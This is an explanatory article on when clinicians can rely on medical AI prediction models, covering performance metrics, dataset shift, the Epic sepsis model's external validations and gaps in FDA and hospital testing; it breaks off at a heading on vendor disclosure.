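# When clinicians may act on medical AI whose reliable operating conditions are unknown

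## What does it mean not to know a medical AI model's operating conditions?

Medical AI models are computer programs that take in data about a patient, such as a few blood results, years of electronic records or a chest X-ray, and return an output meant to help with that patient's care. One model returns a risk score, such as a 12% chance that a patient with chronic lung disease will get worse within a year. Another raises an alert on a ward computer when such a score passes a cut-off. Imaging models mark a suspected nodule on a scan or measure the volume of an organ, and some systems also recommend a treatment or a dose. Hospitals can use the same output in different ways. The ECLAIR guidelines for buyers of radiology software, *To buy or not to buy* (2021), advise departments to decide before purchase whether the product will serve as a second reader, sort scans by urgency or check quality.

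Many of these outputs are based on an estimated probability that the patient has a condition now (diagnosis) or will develop it (prognosis). Developers compare the estimates with what happened to real patients and publish the results. But those patients came from particular hospitals, where staff examined them with particular machines in particular years. The doctor or nurse who reads the output often cannot tell whether the good results apply to the patient they are treating. Whether they can still justify acting on the output is a question that involves statistics, philosophy and law, and answering it requires defining some terms first.

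### Measuring performance

In an example where all the details and figures are invented, a hospital uses software to detect sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The software calculates a score from each patient's vital signs and blood results and flags anyone whose score passes a cut-off. Its vendor reports a sensitivity of 0.80, meaning that it flags 80% of patients who have sepsis, and a specificity of 0.90, meaning that it leaves 90% of patients without sepsis unflagged. The prevalence, or share of patients in the group who have sepsis, is 5%.

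A nurse cannot tell from the vendor's two figures how likely a flagged patient is to have sepsis. Among 1,000 patients, 50 have sepsis, and the alert flags 40 of them (80%) and misses 10. Of the 950 patients without sepsis, it correctly does not flag 855 (90%) but flags the other 95. So 40 of the 135 flagged patients, or about 30%, have sepsis.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
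| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

So 40 of the 135 flagged patients have sepsis, or about 30%. This is the positive predictive value (PPV), the probability that a flagged patient has the condition. In general form:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{prevalence})} = \frac{0.80 \times 0.05}{0.80 \times 0.05 + 0.10 \times 0.95} \approx 0.30$$

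Among the 865 patients without an alert, 10 have sepsis, so the absence of an alert lowers the probability of sepsis from 5% to about 1.2%. An alert raises it to about 30%. Seven alerts in ten are false, which surprises people who expect better from 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Patients without sepsis outnumber those with it nineteen to one, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alerts.

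Only patients with the condition enter into sensitivity, and only those without it into specificity. A change in nothing but the ratio of the two groups therefore leaves both figures where they were, as *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) explains. The positive predictive value does move: a ward with less sepsis gets a larger share of false alerts from the same software. (Real wards seldom differ in that ratio alone.)

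Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the cut-off; lowering it makes the alert catch more sepsis but raises more false alarms. The AUC and calibration describe the scores themselves. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about one in five patients given a 20% risk will turn out to have the condition.

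A model can have a high AUC and very poor calibration. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with ADNEX, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant and had an AUC of 0.91 in their data. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, because patients would still be ranked in the same order, but the model would then give a woman who almost certainly has cancer a risk below 1%. They add that no AUC is high enough to show by itself that a model is useful.

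The choice of test patients matters just as much. Internal validation tests a model on patients from the same population as the development data, for instance some held back from development. External validation tests the finished model on patients from a place or period not used to build it, and local validation tests it on patients at the hospital that plans to use it. In a silent trial, a hospital runs the model on current patients but hides its output from the clinicians treating them.

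Vendors often call a model "validated" after one external validation. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, want the word dropped because a single study of this kind is "only a snapshot". One of their examples is a model for predicting death in hospital from Covid-19, tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. Its average AUC was 0.77, with an expected range of 0.63 to 0.87 in a new group. Calibration was far worse. The expected ratio of observed to predicted deaths ranged from 0.23 to 1.89, so the model might predict about four times the true number of deaths in one hospital and little more than half the true number in another. The paper's title is stronger than its argument, however. Van Calster and colleagues would find good, consistent results from tens of varied sites very reassuring, but they argue that such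 results cannot guarantee how the model will perform at the next site.

### Operating conditions

A model's operating conditions are the patients, equipment, data, setting, users, period and software version for which someone has shown that its performance holds. Some of these are easy to write down. *SMART*, a 2026 scheme for documenting clinical AI, includes a sample fact sheet for a model that predicts flare-ups of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). The sheet limits the model's use to hospital outpatient clinics and to patients aged 40 or over who have a confirmed diagnosis and at least 12 months of records.

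Setting can matter even when the disease and the model are the same. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues describe a study at 17 centres in seven countries in which 26% of women with an ovarian tumour at specialist cancer centres had a malignant one, compared with 10% at other centres. All the models tested ranked patients better at the cancer centres. As an example involving equipment, they cite a model that detects hip fractures on X-rays, which had an AUC of 0.78. The AUC fell to 0.67 when researchers compared fracture and non-fracture cases that were alike in age, pain and other patient traits. It fell to 0.52, barely better than chance, when the cases were also alike in factors such as scanner model and the priority of the order.

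Data quality includes what happens when data are missing. A model that reads both clinical notes and vital signs will sometimes get only the vital signs, and *Before the Clinic* (Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher, 2025) calls for developers to test for that before any clinical use. Users supply many of the inputs as well as reading the output. Among 2,407 women with ovarian tumours, differences between the clinicians who did the assessments accounted for a fifth of the variation in whether the record showed hormone therapy. Some clinicians had asked more thoroughly than others, and they disagreed about what counted as hormone therapy.

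Workflow means the point in a patient's care when the model's output arrives and the decision it informs. *How AI should be used in radiology* (Van Leeuwen, Hedderich and colleagues, 2024) quotes one manufacturer that restricts its product to patients who are not in a life-threatening state and to decisions that can wait. A hospital that used the product to sort emergency scans would be outside those conditions, even if its patients were ordinary.

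A model's predictions can also become less accurate over time. EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, already overestimated the risk in Great Britain and Ireland at the start of a study that ran from 2001 to 2011. Its average predicted risk was 5.6%, while 4.1% of patients died. By the end, it predicted 7.6% and 2.8% died. Its AUC showed no steady decline over those years, so monitoring the AUC alone would not have revealed the problem. The software can change as well. If a vendor retrains the sepsis alert in March, test results from January apply to the old version. *From principles to practice*, a 2026 paper on the governance of clinical AI, includes the model version and the rules for revalidation among the things a provider should specify.

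A model's intended use is different from the conditions under which it works reliably, though documents often conflate them. A manufacturer can intend a model for all adult inpatients after testing it in one hospital. Medicine has a similar problem with drugs, which benefit patients only as part of what some philosophers call an intervention ensemble, meaning the drug together with the knowledge, practices and limits of use it needs.

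Makers of automated vehicles call the conditions a driving system is built for its operational design domain. The standard SAE J3016 defines these as the conditions under which the system is "specifically designed to function", including geography, time of day and road features (quoted in Ryan and McDermid, *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, 2024). Aviation has since adopted the concept, according to *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026). Draft United Nations rules for driverless vehicles required manufacturers to describe the domain in detail, including weather, lighting and other road users (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). A UN forum adopted the rules in June 2026.

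Measurement science already has terms for the conditions under which an instrument works. The international vocabulary of measurement, maintained by a joint committee of scientific and standards bodies (the JCGM), defines a "rated operating condition" as one that must hold during measurement for the instrument to perform as designed. It separately defines the measuring interval, or range, as the values that the instrument can measure with a stated uncertainty. A clinical thermometer's rated operating conditions would cover room temperature, and its measuring interval would cover body temperature. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) argues that a clinical AI system needs a "safe operational zone" that corresponds to an instrument's range and operating limits.

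The parallel with physical components works well for what a manufacturer ought to state, but less well for what a user can check. As Ryan and McDermid observe, a simple sensor can detect when a physical component leaves its safe temperature range. A machine-learning model works on arrays of numbers, and the boundary of what it handles well may not follow any line a person would think to draw. In their example, image software labels street art on a building as a bus. Similarly, a sepsis model can receive blood results from a patient unlike any in its tests and return a score that looks no different from the rest.

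### Three ways of not knowing

A model's operating conditions may be unknown because nobody has studied them. If no one has tested the sepsis alert on pregnant women, nobody, including the vendor, knows its sensitivity in that group. Finding out requires a new study, because no existing document contains the answer.

In other cases, someone has tested the model but the clinician can't see the results. When van Leeuwen and colleagues collected intended-use statements for 139 radiology AI products on the European market, only 29 named the patient population, and manufacturers rarely made such statements public. Manufacturers could easily fix this by publishing the results, but until they do, clinicians can't tell an unpublished study from one that was never done. If a leaflet doesn't mention children, the company may have tested its model on children and left the results out, or it may never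 have tested it on them.

In the remaining case, which is the hardest, the vendor has stated the conditions and the clinician has read them, but cannot tell whether this patient meets them. Age is easy to check, but "at least 12 months of records" is harder if half of a patient's care took place elsewhere. A patient may also meet every written criterion and still be unusual in a way that matters to the model. For example, if a sepsis alert's documents say "adult inpatients", they cover a 70-year-old inpatient who is on dialysis and takes steroids, which can hide a fever and raise the white cell count. Christensen and colleagues describe the same difficulty for vehicles and aircraft: the range of a single parameter can be quite evident, but the ways in which parameters interact are sometimes almost impossible to define in advance. The problem is again partly a lack of study, since the tests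 covered adults but perhaps hardly any like her. Even so, longer documentation or one more validation study might not establish whether the alert is reliable for her.

### Believing, acting and escaping blame

Suppose the alert goes off for the patient. Is the clinician entitled to believe it? Is the clinician entitled to act on it? If the action harms her, will the law hold the clinician blameless? The answer can be yes to one of these questions and no to another, though people tend to answer them all at once by saying whether the model is "trustworthy".

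In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) distinguish believing an algorithm's output from acting on it. In their example, an algorithm reliably detects that a premature baby has an increased risk of sepsis. To be safe, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for the first symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both groups accept the prediction but weigh overtreatment against undertreatment differently, and knowing the algorithm's accuracy cannot settle that disagreement. Durán and Jongsma conclude that justified belief in the output is necessary but not sufficient for acting on it.

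If a sepsis alert has a positive predictive value of 30%, a clinician who hears it is not justified in believing that the patient has sepsis, because the patient probably does not. It may still be right to take blood cultures or even start treatment, because a 30% chance of something so dangerous can be reason enough. To act on the alert, though, the clinician must be justified in believing that the probability is 30%. Unknown operating conditions undermine that justification, because the 30% was calculated from a sensitivity, a specificity and a prevalence that may not hold for patients like this one.

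The fact that the alert went off may also explain a doctor's decision to give antibiotics but not justify it. *Justifiability and AI*, a 2026 paper, takes this distinction from the philosophy of action, where a motivating reason is what moved someone to act and a normative reason is what counts in favour of the act.

Blame is different again, because it usually comes up after something has gone wrong, and even a careful decision can end badly. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) therefore judges a clinician's diligence by the quality of the decision process, not by the result. If the woman on dialysis has a severe allergic reaction to an antibiotic she turns out not to have needed, that alone does not show that the doctor was wrong to give it. Nor would her recovery show that the doctor had good grounds to rely on the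 alert.

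## Why does a model that passed its tests fail somewhere else?

The sensitivity, specificity and prevalence behind the invented alert's 30% figure can all change when another hospital uses the software. Researchers call the cause dataset shift, a difference between the data developers used to build or test a model and the data it receives in use.

Dataset shifts can be sorted by what changes. In the table below, *x* is all the information the model receives about a patient, and *y* is whether the patient has the condition. P(*y* | *x*) is the probability of the condition given that information.

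| Type of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example for a sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | P(*y*) | P(*x* \| *y*) | Fewer patients have sepsis, but those who do have the same symptoms and results |
| Case mix | P(*x*) | P(*y* \| *x*) | Patients are older and sicker, but a given set of results carries the same risk |
| Concept | P(*y* \| *x*) | Nothing need stay the same | The same results carry a different risk, perhaps because the hospital defines sepsis differently |

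A pure prevalence shift doesn't change sensitivity, specificity or the AUC, but the positive predictive value and calibration no longer hold. A pure case-mix shift has roughly the opposite effect. If the model gave every kind of patient the correct risk before, it still does, but its AUC can fall if the new patients are more alike and so harder to rank. A concept shift can worsen all of these measures. Moving a model between hospitals usually involves all three shifts.

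### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-known failure of this kind is the sepsis model from Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software to a large share of US hospitals. Epic released the model in 2018 and reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) found an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. The model raised an alert in 18% of hospitalisations but still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of flagged patients had it. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 who had not received timely antibiotics, so it added little to what clinicians were already doing.

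Different patients were only part of the reason. Epic and Karandeep Singh's team also tested the model differently, as Singh, the senior researcher, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use in different ways, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh's team used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and excluded scores produced after a clinician had acted. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong but addressed a less useful question. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it partly predicted sepsis from a doctor's existing suspicion of it.

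Definitions don't fully explain these failures. Across nine hospitals in a single network, the Epic sepsis model's AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. It beat the first version in all four, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. But even though each system had adjusted the model to its own patients, Michigan had to set the cut-off at a score of 14 to catch 60% of sepsis cases,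 while Emory Healthcare in Georgia had to set it at 37. A hospital that copied another's cut-off could get far more or far fewer alerts than it expected.

Results also depend on whether researchers evaluate each score or each patient's whole stay. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, but *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* points out that many studies judge such models by the stay. Wong and colleagues did both in the 2026 evaluation, and at Michigan the AUC was 0.82 per stay but 0.72 per score. The lower figure is closer to the position of a nurse, who sees one score when looking at the screen.

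### Different patients

Suppose the invented sepsis alert moves from a ward where 5% of patients have sepsis to one where 1% do, and its sensitivity and specificity stay at 0.80 and 0.90. Among 1,000 patients, 10 now have sepsis and the alert flags 8 of them. It also flags 99 of the 990 patients without sepsis. Only 8 of the 107 flagged patients have the condition:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{0.80 \times 0.01}{0.80 \times 0.01 + 0.10 \times 0.99} \approx 0.075$$

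The positive predictive value falls from about 30% on the first ward to about 7.5% on the second, so a nurse there checks about 13 flagged patients for each one with sepsis, instead of three or four. Sensitivity and specificity are the same on both wards, so the vendor's test could not have revealed this drop. A higher AUC does not guarantee a higher positive predictive value either. In the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied in 2026, MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUC (0.92) and the least sepsis (2.2%), and 20% of its flagged patients had sepsis. In Oregon the AUC was 0.85, but sepsis was three times as common and 26% of flagged patients had it.

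Prevalence depends on how sepsis is defined as well as on the ward. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent trial of the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 198,494 encounters in a Massachusetts hospital group. Sepsis occurred in 2.9% of encounters by the definition most common in research, 2.0% by the one for public health surveillance and 1.2% by the one for hospital quality reporting. The AUC was 0.89, 0.85 and 0.94 respectively, although the scores and patients were the same.

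Case mix can affect a model's performance even when prevalence doesn't change. A new infection is easier to detect in a patient who arrives at the emergency department from home with a fever and a racing heart than in a cancer patient who has spent three weeks in hospital and may have had abnormal blood results throughout. The second Epic model did better where more of the sepsis began in the emergency department. This fits the case-mix explanation, but four health systems are too few to rule out others.

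A model can also fail when it moves between departments of the same hospital. In *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance*, 95.1% of the clinical variables had a statistically significant link with sepsis in the emergency department, but only 37.7% did in intensive care. Some of that gap may come from group size, since small groups of patients yield fewer significant results. Lactate, a blood marker of poor oxygen supply, was the only variable linked with sepsis in all nine departments. Machine-learning models held up better across departments than scores with fixed rules.

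A single pooled test result reflects the mix of patients at the test site, so it can hide differences in performance between groups of patients. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review of six studies, describes an image model that its developers later tested on older trauma patients. Sensitivity was almost the same (86%, compared with 85% in the earlier test), but specificity fell from 94% to 70%, which raised the number of false alarms from 6 to 30 for every 100 patients without the condition.

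### Different machines and records

Two hospitals with identical patients can still give a model different data if one takes blood on arrival and the other an hour later. According to Epic's guidance, the second sepsis model's scores are unreliable in the first hour if no blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour without one. These patients made up 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan. Michigan's AUC of 0.82 therefore reflects only the other 70% of its sepsis cases. The excluded patients had no reliable score before they developed sepsis because of when their blood was tested.

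How people make a recording can affect a model's accuracy more than which machine they use. The review *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* describes a handwriting model that researchers tested each time on a language left out of its training. Its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, fell from about 82% to between 38% and 65%, where guessing would give 50%. A voice model's AUC dropped from 0.98 to 0.78 on recordings from other groups of speakers. Models using brain scans sometimes kept their accuracy on new data. One trained on a large public collection was 96.4% accurate on that collection and 98.2% accurate on scans from a hospital in Jammu, India. An internal test can't show which models will fail elsewhere, because its records all come from the same languages, clinics and machines as the training data.

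### Shortcuts

Sometimes a model gets the right answers by using a shortcut, a cue that goes with the disease in the training data because of how a hospital works, not because of the disease itself. For example, if sicker patients have their X-rays taken in bed with a portable machine, signs of the portable machine will predict pneumonia.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three US institutions. They trained a model on images from the National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai Hospital. Pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai. The model's AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two institutions, but 0.815 on images from the third, in Indiana. They also found that a model could identify which of the two training institutions an X-ray came from more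 than 99.9% of the time. Such a model can score well by recognising the hospital and predicting pneumonia more often for images from Mount Sinai.

They then tested that explanation by choosing the training images so that pneumonia was either equally common at both institutions or ten times as common at one. When it was equally common, the model did about as well in Indiana as on its own test. With the tenfold difference, its score on its own test rose, but its score in Indiana did not. This is stronger evidence than a simple drop between hospitals, because the researchers changed only how useful the shortcut was. The ordinary test misses the problem because images held back from the same two institutions contain the same shortcut, so a model that relies on it still scores well.

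Many early models for detecting Covid-19 on chest X-rays had the same weakness. Their developers had often taken images of infected patients from one collection and images of uninfected patients from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that such models relied on features like the lettering at the edge of the film, and did much worse on images from new hospitals. They also warned that some shortcuts work in more than one hospital, so a model can pass external validation and still be using one. In the portable-machine example, the model would score well at any second hospital that also X-rays its sickest patients in bed.

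Doctors also cannot expect to find every shortcut by looking at the images. *Deploying clinical machine learning?* (Lu, Chang and colleagues, 2021) cites experiments in which models could tell patients' race from chest X-rays shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels, too small for anyone to recognise as X-rays.

### Patients hidden in the average

A model may perform badly for one group of patients during its test without anyone noticing, because the other patients outnumber them. In the silent trial in Massachusetts, the overall AUC was 0.89 by the research definition of sepsis, but only 0.75 among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department. About two-thirds of all encounters were emergency department visits that ended with the patient going home, and hardly any of those patients had sepsis. The AUC compares every patient who has the condition with every patient who doesn't, so people with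 sprained ankles and minor infections add many easy comparisons. The 0.75 is more relevant to a nurse on a ward, who never has to make those comparisons.

Some kinds of patient are so rare in the data that a test contains almost none of them. In *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions* (2025), Pias, Afrose and colleagues created artificial records of such patients. They took real intensive-care records of people who had survived with healthy vital signs and changed one or more of those signs to dangerous values, such as very slow breathing or very low blood sugar. They then gave the altered records to models they had trained to predict death in hospital.

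The models missed 66% of the critical cases. When only one vital sign was abnormal, the three main models caught between 22% and 38%. One of them estimated the risk of death for a patient with a body temperature below 34°C at 8% or less, well below its 22% alarm threshold. When six vital signs were abnormal at once, the simplest model caught 6% and the best caught 69%. The simplest model could only treat risk as either rising or falling as a vital sign increased, though breathing rates and blood pressures are dangerous at both extremes. Training on additional, artificial examples of patients who died made little difference.

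An ordinary test would not have exposed these gaps. Pias and colleagues note that developers usually set aside 10–15% of their data for testing. Only 13% of the patients in the study's main dataset had died, so a test set of that size would include few critical patients of any one kind.

The 66% comes from constructed cases, so it doesn't estimate how many dying patients such models would miss on a ward. Patients with one extreme reading and perfect values for everything else over 48 hours may be very rare. Doctors reviewed only 18 of the 177,507 cases. The researchers used published ranges of healthy values to label the rest as deaths, although many real patients with such readings survive. The models were also research models, not products on sale. Even so, a risk score has a serious defect if it barely changes when a patient's breathing becomes dangerously slow, and a good AUC had not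 ruled that defect out.

### Models that tie on the test

Training data rarely determine a single best model. Developers can usually produce many models that score about the same on the test but work differently inside, a problem called underspecification. Test results provide no basis for choosing among them, and the problem does no visible harm until the data change and the models' predictions begin to differ.

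D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained several copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The copies differed only in the random numbers used to start training. They did about equally well on the standard test, but their results varied more on photographs from a type of camera that was not in the training data.

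*Cross-Dataset Generalization in Phonocardiogram Murmur Classification* found a similar pattern with nine deep-learning models that detect heart murmurs from sound recordings. Their internal AUCs ranged from about 0.82 to 0.90, but their results on two outside datasets diverged sharply. Bigger models had no advantage on the internal test. One with about a million parameters had an AUC of 0.903, while one with 30 million had 0.865. This comparison is less controlled than the one with retinal photographs because the nine models had different designs and their internal scores weren't exactly equal.

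If the vendor retrains the sepsis alert, the new version may therefore give different results from the old one for an unusual patient, such as the woman on dialysis who takes steroids, even if both versions get the same test score.

### Drift, and the effects of the model itself

Conditions at a single hospital can drift away from those of the original test. Lu and colleagues, who interviewed people with experience of building clinical AI, list the ordinary causes: patient populations change, departments replace equipment, vendors modify software, and professional bodies update their guidance. EuroSCORE, the heart surgery model, drifted over a decade until it predicted more than twice the true death rate. Performance doesn't always decline quickly. In the Massachusetts silent trial, Dutta and colleagues checked the AUC weekly for five and a half months and detected no decline.

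No test can include data from the future. Developers can at least test a model on patients from a later period than those in its training data, but they seldom do. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* reviewed 169 studies of AI for kidney disease and found none with a separate test of this kind.

The model can also cause the change. In the 2026 evaluation of Epic's second version, a patient counted as having sepsis only if there was organ damage and a clinician had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. If the alert goes off for someone whose kidneys are failing for another reason, and the doctor orders cultures and antibiotics to be safe, the patient meets the definition and the false alert counts as correct. Wong and colleagues accept that this may have inflated their results, but they think the effect was limited because sepsis rates did not change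 after the new version arrived and all four systems had already been using alerts from the old one.

Good treatment distorts the figures in the opposite direction. In the invented example, the alert flags 135 of 1,000 patients, and 40 of them have sepsis. If it goes off early enough for antibiotics to stop 10 of the 40 from becoming ill enough to meet the hospital's definition of sepsis, the records will show only 30 cases among the 135 alerts. The positive predictive value will fall from 30% to 22%, even though the alert worked as intended. If the vendor retrains the model on those records, it will learn to rate patients like these 10 as low risk. Neither the original test nor a silent trial could detect these effects, because nobody acts on the alerts during either one.

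### How much do results usually change?

Most models have never been tested elsewhere. In the kidney disease review, 21 of the 169 studies included an external test, as did 18.8% of those in *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*. Published external results may also be better than typical ones because, as the brain tumour review notes, teams with strong models have more reason to seek an outside test.

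Average performance can change little in outside tests and still be a poor guide to how a model will perform at a particular hospital. *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* pooled 29 studies of models that diagnose lupus, an autoimmune disease. Average sensitivity was 0.92 in studies with only internal validation and 0.90 in those with external validation. But the reviewers would expect the sensitivity in a new external study to fall anywhere from 0.32 to 0.99, so such a model might catch nearly every case at the next hospital or miss about two-thirds of them.

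*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct comparison. It compares the results of 22 studies, covering more than 2.3 million patients, with the figures Epic had published. The sepsis model in this comparison is the first version.

| Epic tool | AUC reported by Epic | Average AUC in outside tests | Lowest and highest AUC in outside tests |
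|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration Index | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 |
| Sepsis Model | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 |
| Unplanned Readmission Model | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 |
| End-of-Life Care Index | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 |

Validation for one use of a clinical model can provide evidence about another. The Deterioration Index, which predicts death or an unplanned move to intensive care, had AUCs from 0.72 to 0.85 among surgical patients at seven hospitals, not far from its results for general admissions. *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* (Safavi-Naini, Meftah and colleagues, 2026) describes each use by features such as the disease, the care setting and the task, and goes too far in arguing, as a general rule, that validation for one combination provides "minimal evidence" about any other.

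Other models have transferred well too. Brajer, Cozzi and colleagues (2020), in *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model*, tested a model that estimates, at admission, an adult patient's chance of dying in the hospital. Across 75,247 hospitalisations its AUC stayed between 0.84 and 0.89, and its results on new patients were similar to those on past records from several sites. One likely reason is that hospitals all record a death in the same way, but they disagree about what counts as sepsis and when it began. However, a model's calibration can worsen even when its AUC holds steady. *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma*, a review of models for an eye cancer, includes one whose AUC went from 0.849 to 0.861 in an outside test while its calibration got worse.

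Before anyone outside Epic had tested them, the Deterioration Index and the first sepsis model had similar reported AUCs, 0.80 for the index and 0.76 to 0.83 for the sepsis model. In outside tests, the index kept its performance on average, while the sepsis model lost most of its advantage over chance at some hospitals. A buyer could not have predicted this difference from the reported AUCs.

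## How much are clinicians told about where a model works?

Anyone who wants to know more about a model than its AUC can start with the public records of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. Nearly all AI devices reach the US market through the agency's 510(k) pathway, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale and usually does not have to run a new clinical trial. The older device may have been cleared the same way, so gaps in its evidence can carry over to the new one.

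### What the public records contain

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, tried to count the devices that had been tested in a clinical trial. They searched the FDA's summary pages for every AI device it had authorised by 5 December 2025, looking for links to ClinicalTrials.gov, the main US register of trials. They also searched a database of medical papers for the names of devices and manufacturers alongside outcomes such as death or readmission.

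Of the 1,357 devices, 34 (2.5%) were linked to a registered trial. Twelve of these had results on the register, and 12 had a journal paper. Only three had a trial whose main outcome was something patients would notice, such as survival, serious illness or the ability to manage daily life. For 28 of the 34, the main outcome was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure. Radiology had 1,059 of the devices and three of the trials.

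The title's "3 actually tested" claims more than this method can show. The search would miss any study that the manufacturer never registered or published. It would probably also miss a trial that began after the FDA cleared the device, because the summary would not mention it. Abulibdeh and colleagues could not open some summaries. They also did not compare these devices with devices without AI, which may have equally little supporting evidence.

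An earlier count suggests that the search missed a good deal. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined the FDA's summaries for 691 AI devices cleared up to 2023 and found that 53 described data collected prospectively, meaning from patients followed forward in time. That is more than the 34, from about half as many devices, although collecting data prospectively is a lower bar than running a registered trial. The 34 may also be slightly too high, because Abulibdeh and colleagues call all of them prospective trials but class four as retrospective in one of their tables.

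A trial can show where a model works without measuring deaths, but only if it includes different kinds of patients and reports their results separately. Only nine of the 34 trials reported results for any subgroup. Three reported results by race or ethnicity, and none by language. Five of the 12 trials of heart devices excluded pregnant women, and nearly all the trials excluded children. About three-quarters enrolled fewer than 500 people.

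Most devices have no linked trial, so the FDA's summary may be the only public account of how the manufacturer tested them. Many of the 691 summaries lacked basic facts:

| Fact about the test | Summaries that gave it |
|---|---|
| Number of patients or cases | 46.7% |
| Whether data collection was prospective or retrospective | 44.1% |
| Where the test took place | 18.4% |
| Demographic characteristics of the patients | 4.5% |

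Among summaries that gave the sample size, the median was 300. For the invented sepsis alert, a test on 300 ordinary inpatients would include about 15 with sepsis. If the alert caught 12 of them, the vendor could report a sensitivity of 80%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval would run from about 55% to 93%. The vendor could narrow that range by recruiting extra patients with sepsis, but the test group would then be less representative of ordinary inpatients.

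*FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found that manufacturers reported no test on patients or their records for 22.8% of devices, relying instead on technical or clinical similarity to an older product. They reported an analysis of past cases for another 68.6% and a formal trial for 8.6%.

Even if a summary leaves out a fact, someone may have studied the question. The manufacturer may have the figures, and the FDA may have seen them.

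### Do hospitals test models themselves?

A hospital can make up for poor documents by testing the model on its own patients. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, 2025), the largest survey of whether hospitals do so, used answers from 2,425 hospitals in 2023. Of these, 65% used predictive models, mostly supplied by their electronic records vendor. Among the users, 61% said they had checked accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% said they had checked for bias. Hospitals were more likely to have done these checks if they had higher operating margins, belonged to a larger system or built their own models.

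About four in ten hospitals using such models did not report a local accuracy check. The share without an adequate check is probably higher, since a hospital could answer yes after a quick look at a few dozen records.

A newer survey suggests a great improvement, but the evidence is weak. UPMC (2026), a Pittsburgh health system that ran the survey with the firm KLAS Research, reports that 92% of organisations evaluate AI tools from outside suppliers before using them. The survey covered only "more than two dozen" leaders, so one person's answer could change the result by up to four percentage points. Many of the tools they had in mind don't predict anything about a patient, since the most common use was writing clinical notes, followed by billing. "Evaluate" also covered everything from a formal testing protocol to a small informal pilot, and only 44% had a dedicated platform or environment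 for testing. UPMC has built its own testing platform, so it has some interest in finding that others lack one.

The 92% and 61% figures therefore measure different things, and the gap between them is poor evidence of a trend. A nurse who wants to know whether anyone has tested the sepsis alert on the hospital's own patients would have to ask.

### What vendors must disclose

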